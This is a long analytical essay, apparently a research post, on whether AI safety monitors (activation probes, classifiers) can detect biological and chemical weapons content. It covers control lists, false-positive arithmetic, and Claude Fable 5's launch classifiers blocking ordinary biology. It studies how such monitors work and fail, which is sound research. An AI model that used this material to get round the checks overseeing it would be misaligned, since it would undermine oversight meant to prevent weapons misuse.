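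The signals were weak, however. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a plain-language account, Wei, Siegel and Henderson put the correlation for mutations at about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they consider far too low for reliable misuse. The paper's ethics statement likewise says that the findings do not directly indicate a real-world threat. The virulence data covered only influenza A, and the researchers did not keep related strains apart, so a probe may have scored higher by recognising lineages. Some of the signal may also come from simple patterns in the sequence letters, since probes on a Llama language model with no training on DNA sequences produced correlations between half and two-thirds as strong as those from Evo 2.

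The remaining signal may exist because viruses share much of their biology with the cells they infect. Bigot and colleagues give the example of retroviruses, many of whose proteins have cellular counterparts. Alternatively, some excluded data may have entered the training set. *Decode-gLM*, a study of a different genome model, describes a feature for viral regulatory DNA that appeared even though the developers had excluded viral genomes. The researchers traced it to contamination in reference databases.

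Given these findings, a developer may be able to train a detector without adding hazardous sequences to the model's training data. But anyone who downloads the model has access to the same signals and can run it without the detector. Chan and colleagues observe that monitoring is unenforceable once a model's weights are public, and cite a survey in which 61.5% of the biological tools classified as potentially dangerous were fully open source. RFdiffusion3, RoseTTAFold3 and Evo 2 are available for download, so a monitor would mainly help with versions that a company runs on its own servers.

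### From hazard classes to list entries

Probes can distinguish narrower categories when researchers have good labels for them. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (Guntoro, Dack and colleagues, 2026), a hackathon project, paired bacterial genes for antibiotic resistance with other genes of similar length and composition from the same genomes. A linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.888, and an attention probe reached 0.977. For genes involved in bacterial virulence, a linear probe reached 0.833. Five more probes each separated genes for resistance to one class of antibiotic from those for the other four, with AUROCs above 0.98. SAE features were less consistent, though the team used an existing SAE not trained for this task.

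These are closer to categories a control list could use. The Australia Group includes virulence and resistance to medical countermeasures among the traits that can "endow or enhance pathogenicity", the test it applies to some genes from listed bacteria. But resistance genes are also common in ordinary bacteria, including those from chicken guts and human skin in this study. Guntoro and colleagues used separate genomes for training and testing when they tested for resistance, but they don't describe grouping the genes by similarity. Since bacteria can pass resistance genes between species, close copies of a gene could have appeared in both the training and test data.

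Detection was much worse on sequences written by an AI model, where a probe reached an AUROC of only 0.599 at predicting whether the prompt had been associated with antibiotic resistance. The labels described the prompts, and the new sequences may not confer resistance, so the low score doesn't show that the probe would miss working resistance genes. Anyone monitoring a design model will also lack reliable labels for new sequences until someone tests the sequences in a laboratory.

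The four leading features in *VFUSE* match the Australia Group's list only loosely. Their most prominent examples were a viper neurotoxin, a monkeypox protein that helps the virus evade the immune system, a plant protein that disables ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machinery), and a toxin from mosquito saliva. The monkeypox protein would be covered if its gene counts as specific to that virus. The list names none of the other three, though it does name ricin, which disables ribosomes as the plant protein does. Roughly half of the 22 listed toxins, including saxitoxin and tetrodotoxin, are not proteins, so a protein model would not produce them directly.

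The published results therefore support detectors for broad classes such as toxins, viral proteins and resistance genes, though accuracy varies considerably between test sets. None of these studies tested whether a probe or feature could identify a particular entry on a control list. Identifying ricin, for example, would require distinguishing it from related plant proteins that are not listed, which is harder than separating hazardous proteins from harmless ones of the same length.

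## Could a list entry be turned into something a detector looks for?

To build a detector for a list entry, a developer would need a pattern in the model's activations that appears when the entry applies and not otherwise. The published probes and features respond to topics, or to harm as a developer has defined it. How closely these match a legal category depends on the kind of entry.

### Botulinum toxin has one name and several legal positions

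A name is the easiest kind of entry to recognise. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about botulinum toxin, and since Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for smallpox, a current model may well have one for this toxin. But the name covers several things that the law treats differently. The Australia Group has one entry for botulinum neurotoxins and four for species of bacteria that produce them. A less strict warning list covers any other *Clostridium* strains that make the toxin, and members intend to move such strains to the main list as scientists identify them. Packaged medicines and immunotoxins (toxins attached to antibodies, usually to kill cancer cells) are exempt.

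The table takes four subjects that someone might ask a chatbot about and compares the legal position with the danger of a full answer.

| Subject of the question | Does the list cover the item? | Could a full answer help somebody do harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The approved injection for muscle spasms | No, packaged medicines are exempt | Hardly |
| The paperwork for sending purified toxin to a laboratory abroad | Yes | Hardly |
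| A badly sealed jar of home-canned beans | Probably not, because nobody has isolated the toxin | No, it could prevent a poisoning |
| How to produce the toxin | Yes, once somebody has isolated it | Possibly a great deal |

A detector that recognised the toxin's name would flag all four questions. One that followed the list exactly would flag the questions about shipping and production, while a developer worried about weapons would want to flag only the one about production. It makes sense for the list to cover shipping, because requiring a licence for purified toxin lets an official check who will receive it, but explaining the paperwork doesn't give anyone the toxin.

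A developer also can't assume that a model has already learned what is legal and what isn't. DeLeeuw asked models a few questions about psilocybin, and their refusals seemed to partly follow legal status, but the pattern differed between models.

Published tests on chemistry give some idea of how much the subject alone affects a probe. In one study, He and colleagues tested whether their probe could separate attempts to get chemical weapons information from harmless questions taken from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. There were 895 of these questions about chemistry and 974 about other subjects. On the version of AUROC that emphasises low false-positive rates, the probe for the Llama model scored 87.63% against the other subjects and 68.00% against chemistry. The other two models showed the same gap. The harmful prompts were the same in both comparisons, so the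 difference probably comes mostly from the subject.

Longer conversations make this worse. He and colleagues report that their probe still performs worse in professional dialogues full of technical terms, where a long discussion can produce activations that resemble malicious planning. The pharmacy student's single question is therefore easier to classify than a long conversation with a toxicologist.

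### Families of molecules

Existing software can check whether a chemical belongs to a listed family without using a neural network's activations. Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt (2023), in *Expanding the Australia Group's chemical weapons precursors control list*, explain why officials needed it. The first entry of Schedule 1 covers more than two million chemicals, and even a small family is awkward to check by hand. In one Schedule 2 family, the permitted combinations give only ten molecules, but different salts and isotopically labelled versions bring the number of known chemicals to 84. The entry doesn't list their names or registry numbers, so a customs officer can't check a name on a form against it.

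The Australia Group lists its precursors one by one because many people who use its list are not chemists. That makes the list easier to apply but leaves gaps. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it declared 25 tons of a nerve agent precursor that was missing from the Australia Group's list, though the treaty covered it under an entry for a family of chemicals. Costanzi and colleagues think Syria may have turned to it after struggling to obtain a related precursor that was listed by name.

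Their prototype, the Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT), compares structures instead of words. The user enters a name, a registry number or a structural identifier, a string of text that encodes how a molecule's atoms are connected. The software converts this into a structure and standardises it so that variants of the same chemical look alike. It then searches a database of individually listed chemicals and general structures for the listed families. Within seconds, it shows which entries on which lists cover the chemical, even if nobody has made it before.

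The weak point is the first step, converting a chemical's identifier into a structure. For an isotopically labelled version of one precursor, the software failed with both the name and the registry number but succeeded with the structural identifiers. Costanzi and colleagues therefore recommend adding structural identifiers to the safety data sheets that accompany hazardous chemicals.

Users outside the laboratory ran into similar trouble. A Canadian response team tried the tool on a laptop during a 2022 exercise with simulated chemical incidents, according to *The Nonproliferation Compliance Cheminformatics Tool (NCCT) Moves to Field Testing*, from the Stimson Center, the Washington research institute that led the project. The center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023) reports on tests in June, October and November 2022. The tool could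 identify controlled chemicals quickly "under the right circumstances", but testers sometimes had to look chemicals up in other databases before a search would work. It also could not pick out the relevant words from a declaration form or process many chemicals at once. The center concluded that frontline officers could not use the tool directly. It gives no error rate, so the results show that the method works in principle but not how often it fails.

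American University has since released CMF-CW, a free web application by Costanzi with its own software for converting and matching structures. It checks chemicals against the convention's schedules, the Australia Group's list of precursors and a list of military chemicals from the Wassenaar Arrangement, another export control group.

The NCCT applies a rule on structures whose boundary is the treaty's definition of a chemical family, so a chemist can check any result against the entry, and an amendment requires only a change to the database. A trained detector learns its boundary from examples, and that boundary can differ from the one its developer intended. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, found that a text classifier trained to recognise cyberattacks also began to flag chemical harms and misinformation, though further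 training on general instructions largely corrected this. Since a classifier can generalise from hacking to chemistry, there is little reason to trust an untested probe to respond only to the chemical family it was trained to detect.

The rule also needs a molecule to check, but a conversation may refer only to "the product of the previous step" or describe a substance by its effects. A language model can often work out what such phrases mean, so its activations may contain information that a structure-matching tool never receives.

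Some developers have kept the rule outside the network. *ChemCrow* (2023) describes an early AI agent of the same name, a language model connected to chemistry software. When a user asked how to make a molecule, the agent automatically checked the molecule's registry number against the convention's three schedules and the Australia Group's precursors, and stopped if it found a match. A check on registry numbers can miss variants of a listed molecule, which is the problem the structural tools were built to solve. It also needs a specific molecule to check, so it would not help with a general conversation about chemical weapons.

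### Litres, milligrams and legal cut-offs

None of the probe studies described so far used a legal cut-off as a label, so they provide no direct evidence that activations encode one. There are also reasons to doubt that a probe trained to detect harm would learn such a cut-off by accident. The Australia Group's specification for fermenters has a 20-litre minimum, but the danger does not rise sharply at that size. Sentences about an 18-litre and a 22-litre fermenter may differ by a single number, and both could be about ordinary brewing, yet only the larger fermenter can meet the specification.

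Many quantity limits are even less related to danger because, like the convention's declaration thresholds, they determine when paperwork is required. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)* (2006) required American companies to give 45 days' notice before exporting or importing a Schedule 1 chemical, except for certain transfers of 5 milligrams or less.

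A developer might be able to train a probe to distinguish sentences with values above a threshold from those with values below it, but it is hard to see what the probe would add. Ordinary software can compare two numbers exactly, and a developer can change the threshold when a government amends the list. Finding the right number in a conversation and establishing what it measures is harder, but that is a problem of reading text. Even if software could do this, most of what it flagged would be legitimate equipment orders.

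### General explanation and specific know-how

Technology entries already concern information, so a detector for them would have to distinguish the specific know-how that the law restricts from general explanation. Developers want to make a similar distinction. Sharma and colleagues published a chemical weapons rulebook that classes "very basic or vague information" about such weapons as harmless, which would allow a history lesson but not a set of instructions.

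An answer's specificity is difficult to measure even when the whole answer is available. In the tests of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues used language models to write a checklist for each dangerous question and grade the answers against it. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many items as one from a model without safeguards. This definition of detail is usable, but it requires an answer from the unprotected model to the same question, which a monitor on live traffic does not normally have.

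Sharma and colleagues warn that the checklists can fail to distinguish general information from specific content that someone could act on. They also found that high-scoring answers were less useful than those of the unprotected model. A detector trained or tested on such grades could inherit these errors. Using the grades to answer the legal question would add others, because the graders assess how useful the information is to an attacker, not whether it is "required" for a listed item.

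One experiment suggests that text classifiers can stop an answer before it reveals something harmful. Sharma and colleagues looked at what a user would have seen before the output classifier stopped an answer. Across about 10,000 attempts to get harmful information, a language model judged that only 117 of the stopped answers had already revealed something harmful. The classifier may have detected the point at which an answer was becoming specific. Or it may have reacted to the kind of opening that usually comes before dangerous detail, in which case it would also stop some answers that would have stayed general. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it examined only attempts to get harmful information.

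Even a perfect measure of how detailed an answer is would not determine whether the law controls it. An unpublished repair procedure for a listed fermenter may be controlled technology even though it would be of little use to an attacker, and a dangerous method can be exempt if it has been published.

### Control lists and developers' rulebooks

A developer's rulebook is organised around what the user could do with the answer, so the published chemical rulebook covers activities as well as the treaty's substances. For botulinum toxin, a biological rulebook of this kind could allow the student's history and the hospital's instructions but forbid help with production.

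Sharma and colleagues also wrote a description of what their classifiers should allow. It covers school chemistry, common medicines, batteries, cooking and laboratory safety. It also covers harmful requests unrelated to chemical weapons, such as phishing, because the classifiers were meant to detect only chemical weapons content. Adding training examples based on this description improved the classifiers' robustness to attack by over 40%, probably because they could then distinguish harmless requests more clearly. Control lists have exemptions but don't describe ordinary chemistry, so a developer who used only the entries would lack the material behind this improvement.

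An official text can also be used by borrowing the treaty's definition instead of its schedules. When He and colleagues trained a language model as a classifier to compare with their probes, they asked it whether a conversation involved chemical weapons under the convention. They told it to answer no if the chemistry was clearly for a purpose that the treaty permits. In principle, this approach also covers unlisted chemicals. The classifier did worse than the probe on chemistry, but the two differed in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the wording. Judging purpose from a conversation is also much less certain than looking up a chemical.

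The best argument for lists is accountability. An exporter who disputes a decision can argue about the meaning of an entry that governments have agreed on and published. Users have less to go on with developers' rulebooks. Sharma and colleagues published an example rulebook but used a different one for the prototype that outsiders spent thousands of hours attacking, so users can't learn from a published example which rules apply to them. If a company blocked the student's answer, citing a public entry would at least give the student something specific to dispute, although it would not show that the company had applied the entry correctly.

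Agreement takes time, and new weapons can appear in the meantime. The nerve agent used in the attempted murder of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018 was not on the convention's schedules, and member states did not approve an amendment to cover it until December 2019. The Australia Group then added 24 precursors, but Costanzi and colleagues found that some precursors of the newly scheduled agents were still not covered. The review *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons* argues that the schedules suited the weapons of the late twentieth century and are too rigid for substances with new structures. A developer can revise a rulebook as soon as tests expose a weakness, as Sharma and colleagues recommend, but nobody outside the company has to agree to the change.

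A learned detector responds to whatever resembles its training examples. This makes it a poor way to enforce a list, but it might help with unlisted agents, since a conversation about making an unfamiliar nerve agent could still trigger it. The studies of probes for chemical weapons have not tested unlisted agents separately. If this works, an alarm will show that the conversation resembles a dangerous one, but a reviewer will have no list entry to check it against.

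### Biosecurity Data Levels

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, proposes Biosecurity Data Levels, which combine official rules with a judgement about what information makes possible. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out five levels for data that developers might use to train biological AI models. Despite the similar name, these levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

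| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered by the other levels | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Checks on the user's identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
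| 4 | Enhanced traits in variants of viruses that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

The five levels sort data by the abilities a model could gain from it, so they are more like a rulebook than a list of pathogens. They are also graded, whereas an item is either on a control list or not. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. The papers describe this endorsement as a broader call for controls on data, so it is weaker evidence of agreement on the five levels than the news report suggests.

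Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to have some of the strengths of a good control list. They propose an independent Pathogen Data Board that would write clear, objective rules for all scientists, including those without government funding. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. The present definitions are not yet that objective, because each restricted level covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. The companion paper criticises American research policy for relying on the same phrase, and proposes that the board specify virus families, types of data and quantities. The levels would then be much more like a control list, and would also need regular amendment.

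The levels assume a link between the types of data a model is trained on and the abilities it gains, which is also open to dispute. Some evidence supports the link: two biological models did worse on tests involving viruses when their developers left out viral data. But the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that it isn't feasible to identify in advance which data points to exclude so that a model loses risky abilities but keeps related beneficial ones. The main option would be to exclude large amounts of data. Bloomfield and colleagues would instead restrict access to the data, so approved scientists could still use it. Their proposal still depends on the link, however, and they acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will survive and spread. If models can generally do this without laboratory measurements,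 the levels would need revision.

Another concern is that the restrictions could delay the response to an outbreak. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher asks how the system would have worked in the first weeks of the COVID-19 outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend lifting the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. That would help once officials had recognised the outbreak, but the earliest data might arrive before then.

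The levels are at most a possible source of categories for monitoring a model's internals. They apply to new data before anyone trains a model on it, and a type of data that helps train a protein model may not help a person reading a chatbot's answer. They also cover a narrower range of hazards than the control lists. All the restricted levels concern viruses, so data on botulinum toxin, which comes from bacteria, would be at level 0.

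## How much legitimate science would be flagged?

Any detector for hazardous biology will mostly process legitimate work, whether it follows a control list or a developer's rules, because very few people who ask about pathogens want to make weapons. Even an accurate detector therefore raises far more false alarms than correct ones, and most of the false ones affect people who study or treat disease.

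### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a company runs a detector on 10 million exchanges and it flags 0.05% of them, or 5,000. That was the flag rate in Anthropic's month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the other numbers in this example are invented. If 20 of the 10 million exchanges are harmful and the detector catches 18 of them, the other 4,982 flags are false positives. Precision, the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, is then 18/5,000, or 0.36%.

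That sounds like a bad detector, yet it catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags only about one harmless exchange in 2,000. Precision is low because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 500,000 to one. In general,

precision = rh / (rh + f(1 − h)),

where h is the share of all exchanges that are harmful, r is the share of harmful exchanges that the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Here h is two in a million, so false positives swamp correct flags unless f is about as small. Catching all 20 harmful exchanges with the same number of flags would raise precision only to 0.4%. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only 18 exchanges in 10 million. He and colleagues compared their probes at a false-positive rate of 1%, which would mean 100,000 false alarms here.

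The average flag rate over all traffic also doesn't show which users are affected. If biology makes up 2% of the traffic, or 200,000 exchanges, and all 5,000 flags fall on those exchanges, then 2.5% of them are flagged, fifty times the overall rate. A biologist who has 40 exchanges a day would be flagged about once a day.

The second stage of a cascade improves precision. In the trial, Anthropic's probe passed on 5.5% of exchanges, which would be 550,000 of the 10 million. If 19 of those were harmful, precision after the first stage would be 0.0035%. A second stage that cut the 550,000 to 5,000 and lost one harmful exchange would raise precision about a hundredfold, to the 0.36% above. If human reviewers then kept 90% of the harmful exchanges and 1% of the harmless ones, about 16 harmful and 50 harmless exchanges would remain, and precision would be about 25%.

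These gains depend on the stages making different mistakes. If the classifier and the reviewers both wrongly flag a virology paper, the extra check doesn't help the virologist. Human review is also slow, so the company has to decide whether to stop the answer in the meantime, let it continue and review the account later, or give the question to a less capable model. A false alarm disrupts the user much less if it only adds an entry to a reviewer's queue than if it stops their work for the day.

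### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic's earlier filters had a narrow target. In 2025 Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Even so, the filters affected some ordinary work. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page for developers, said the company did not intend to block general scientific discussion, but advised developers to avoid biological and chemical topics if their applications didn't need them.

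Anthropic gave up the narrow approach with Claude Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026. When the model's classifiers detected a request about biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead, and the user saw a notice. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research, and models had become better at real scientific tasks. Its example of the second is a test on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapists use to carry genes into cells. Anthropic's newest models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did, without being trained for the task.

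Anthropic later confirmed that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch. It describes the classifiers as separate, smaller AI systems and doesn't say whether they read activations. The episode is therefore evidence of how hard it is to separate hazardous biology from legitimate biology, but doesn't count against probes in particular.

At launch, Anthropic reported fallbacks, its word for these switches to a weaker model, in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% from the earlier trial, because it covers all subjects and a session can contain many exchanges. It is also a poor guide to how often biology sessions are switched. If 2% of sessions concerned biology, the company could switch every one of them and still report a total below 5%.

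*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test, gives a better idea of what biology users experienced. The tester gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark, 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
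| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how many phases a mixture can have at equilibrium. The overall rate of 36% depends on the tester's choice of subjects, and with so few questions, the difference between school biology and virology could be chance. A company that means to block almost all biology would also block the giraffe question, so the pattern may not be a misfire, as the tester calls it. The test does show that whether a question was blocked depended much more on its subject than on its danger.

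Professional evaluators found the same pattern. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of a broad set of tasks, most of them scientific.

Vals AI also tested Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Opus therefore supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers, which suggests that a student who asked an exam question lost little when Opus answered instead. Software developers could lose more, because a flagged request sent through Anthropic's API produced no answer unless they had turned on the fallback.

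The switch may have mattered more on longer tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work with checkable results, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards switched to Opus. The switched tasks were largely scientific and may have been harder, which could explain some of the gap.

### What scientists complained about

Mike Famulare, who models infectious disease at an institute within the Gates Foundation, reported that Fable 5 refused to answer when his message was just "Hello". *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes his report that his account switched to Opus at the start of almost every session. If so, something besides the greeting probably triggered the classifier, and rewording a question would not have helped him. According to the article, Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request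 for figures on refusals, so nobody outside the company could tell how common such cases were.

Other users' sessions stopped mid-task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a former employee's sarcastic post about the model refusing to help people who work on AI for cancer. The post was about limits on AI development rather than the biology safeguards. Anthropic had hidden those limits from users and expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The biology safeguards were visible from the beginning and affected scientists whether or not they were building AI.

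The most detailed criticism is Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist. The biologist warns that if every new model had the launch safeguards, people could not ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. But the biologist mainly argues that a company imposing such wide restrictions should have to show that its tests of biological risk are sound. Outsiders can't inspect the questions, settings or graded answers in the tests Anthropic used to justify the safeguards.

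To judge Anthropic's standards, the biologist examined a biology benchmark the company had released and reports several errors, including a question about a "human organ" that came with mouse data. This evidence is indirect because the benchmark tests data analysis and is unrelated to weapons. The biologist spent only about an hour on it and concedes that some of the criticisms may be mistaken. The complaint about undisclosed tests doesn't depend on these criticisms, but there is a reason to keep some of the test material private, since a published test of help with weapons could be useful to an attacker.

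The post also argues that slow experiments limit biology more than a shortage of intelligence does. That would make an AI model less useful to a weapons programme, but also less useful for drug discovery. The biologist nonetheless believes that frontier models could save millions of lives. Both claims could be true if models help most with work that already has laboratories and money behind it, which describes a drug company or a state weapons programme better than a lone attacker.

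### The August revision

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a new version of the classifier. Over several weeks, the company had rewritten the rulebook to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. In the company's tests, fallbacks related to biology fell by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says users should notice the difference mainly when they ask about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework, and that health professionals would get more help with clinical tasks.

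Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

A diagram in the announcement arranges requests along a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with dual-use requests in between. The classifier blocks everything beyond a boundary. Anthropic sets that boundary some way into the harmless side, so the classifier also blocks a band of requests that are very likely innocent. Anthropic calls this band a safety margin. At launch the margin covered most of ordinary biology, and the August revision made it much narrower.

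The pharmacy student's question about botulinum toxin would almost certainly have gone to Opus at launch. Whether it would still go there after August is harder to predict. The question is educational and concerns an approved medicine, which the new rules are meant to allow, but it is also about a toxin.

It isn't clear which requests the 85% reduction covers. If it covers all biology requests, and nearly all of them triggered a fallback at launch, about 15% still would, assuming people kept asking the same things. But in September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described 85% fewer interventions on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the reduction was limited to those requests, virologists would have noticed almost no change, though school pupils would have noticed a large one. Neither document gives the number of requests behind the percentage. Both concern biology,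 so it's also unclear what happened to the chemistry students whose questions the launch version had blocked.

Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but it did not publish a miss rate. A company can cut false positives by 85% just by raising the alarm threshold, though the classifier will then miss more attacks. Anthropic also rewrote the rules and used new training data, so a higher threshold probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. But without a miss rate, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from better separating harmful from harmless content and how much from accepting more missed attacks.

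The line has moved little since. Fable 5.1 still sent research and development in the life sciences to the Opus models. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another upgrade, again with strong biology safeguards on the public version. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model without those safeguards, available only to authorised organisations. Five months after the launch, the public classifier still excluded the work of most professional biologists, and their remedy was to apply for verified access.

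### Is the safety margin worth its cost?

Anthropic, the developer, argues that diverting a legitimate question is a nuisance, whereas helping with a biological weapon could contribute to a catastrophe. It reports that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. It adds that capable attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, so a boundary exactly at the edge of the dangerous material would let some of those tasks through.

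The trade-off can be written down. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the expected damage from answering a harmful request, and C the cost of diverting a harmless one. Diverting the request does less damage on average when

pH > (1 − p)C.

In the invented example, the detector had 4,982 false positives and 18 correct flags, or about 277 false positives for each correct flag. Those flags are worthwhile overall if answering a harmful request does at least 277 times as much expected damage as diverting a harmless one. That seems easy to accept for serious help with a biological weapon, even though most such help would never lead to an attack.

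But a safety margin should be judged by the ratio for the extra requests it flags, not the overall ratio, because those requests are the least likely to be harmful. Suppose that widening the boundary adds 100,000 flags and catches one more harmful exchange. The ratio for the extra flags is about 100,000 to one, however good the original 5,000 were. H is also lower for these requests, since a model that explains natural selection gives an attacker nothing that a school textbook doesn't. If a company assumes a large enough H for every request that mentions biology, the formula will justify blocking the whole subject.

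Anthropic justified the launch boundary partly by the danger of each question and partly by the alternative, which it says was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. Compared with that delay, biologists lost little, because they could still use Opus, and everyone else gained a better model. This is a good argument for a temporary margin, but it gets weaker the longer the restrictions last, and it doesn't help somebody like Famulare, whose other work was apparently diverted too.

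When the margin causes legitimate research to be flagged, scientists lose whatever the restricted model can do better than its replacement. Anthropic reports that nearly half of the proteins it had the restricted model, Claude Mythos 5.1, design bound to their targets in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. The figures don't include the replacement, Opus 5, on the same targets, so they don't measure how much a scientist loses by being sent to it. The disagreement is hard to resolve because being much better at designing molecules makes a model both more valuable to a drug company and more worrying to a biosecurity officer.

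### What would have to be measured

To weigh the two errors, a company would need to publish more than an overall flag rate. It could start with rates for separate fields, because a figure for all traffic can hide a near-total block on virology. Rerunning a fixed set of harmless questions from working scientists after every update would also help. The unsigned test of Fable 5 comes with a warning that Anthropic can change the classifier at any time without changing the model, so the test's results apply only to the time of testing.

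To estimate precision, experts must read a sample of flagged exchanges and decide which were harmful, and sometimes they won't be able to tell. Anthropic could not determine whether the suspected weapons research it stopped in 2026 was legitimate, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). Anthropic had investigated these cases, so a reviewer who sees only a single exchange would often do worse. If reviewers could not classify 482 of the 5,000 flags in the invented example, precision might be anywhere from 0.36% to 10%, and a report should give that full range.

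Misses are harder to count. In the example, the detector misses two harmful exchanges among nearly 10 million that it doesn't flag. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 0.2% chance of finding either one. Companies therefore rely on planted attacks, which measure how the detector performs against the people they hire to attack it. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* reports that most people skilled at attacking models can't judge whether a biological answer is dangerous, and most biologists have little experience of attacking models, so the company pairs them up for its most sophisticated tests.

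Researchers could measure the effect on science more directly by doing the same legitimate tasks with the restricted model and with its replacement, then comparing how many they finish and how long they take. Vals AI's two scores are a simple version of this for exam questions. Real research tasks would be more informative, but they raise confidentiality problems. Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to expose its private questions on those terms. A drug company might be just as reluctant to share its unpublished molecules.

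### Would a control list flag more or less?

A detector limited to the control lists would flag much less than the launch version of Fable 5, which blocked questions about giraffes and the electron transport chain. Neither subject is on any list. Researchers studying unlisted viruses, such as those that cause warts, would also avoid the blanket treatment of virology that remained after August.

A list of names would probably flag more exchanges than a narrow rulebook about weapons. If 5% of the 200,000 biology exchanges in the example mentioned a listed organism or toxin, a detector that responded to every mention would flag 10,000, twice as many as before. If 15 of the 20 harmful exchanges named a listed agent, precision would be 0.15%, and the detector would miss the other five. Chemistry could be worse, because the Australia Group's list of precursors includes sodium fluoride, and a detector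 that responded to the name would flag questions about toothpaste.

These flags would also be concentrated among a small group of people. Governments list pathogens because they cause serious disease, and public-health laboratories study them for the same reason. A flag rate of 0.1% across all traffic might be close to 100% for a laboratory that tracks highly pathogenic avian influenza. During an outbreak, farmers, doctors and journalists would ask about the listed strain, so false alarms would rise sharply when people most needed accurate answers.

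A developer could reduce the number of flags by flagging a listed agent only in combination with an activity, such as production, as Anthropic's published chemical rulebook does. Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic designed around offensive tasks, give some idea of the effect. They blocked none of the 15 exam questions on computer security, but almost every question in Vals AI's own cybersecurity tests was still refused. A rule based on activities may therefore spare students but still block professionals. In biology, legitimate professionals may do the same things as attackers. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccine makers, who have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, so a rule against growing a listed pathogen would still flag their work.

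A detector that flags fewer scientists can also miss more of the work that worries a developer. For example, adeno-associated viruses are not known to cause disease, and the Australia Group doesn't list them. A detector built from its list would not flag gene therapists who use these viruses, but it would miss the work that Anthropic cited as a reason for widening its safeguards.

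## Does rewording a request defeat internal monitoring?

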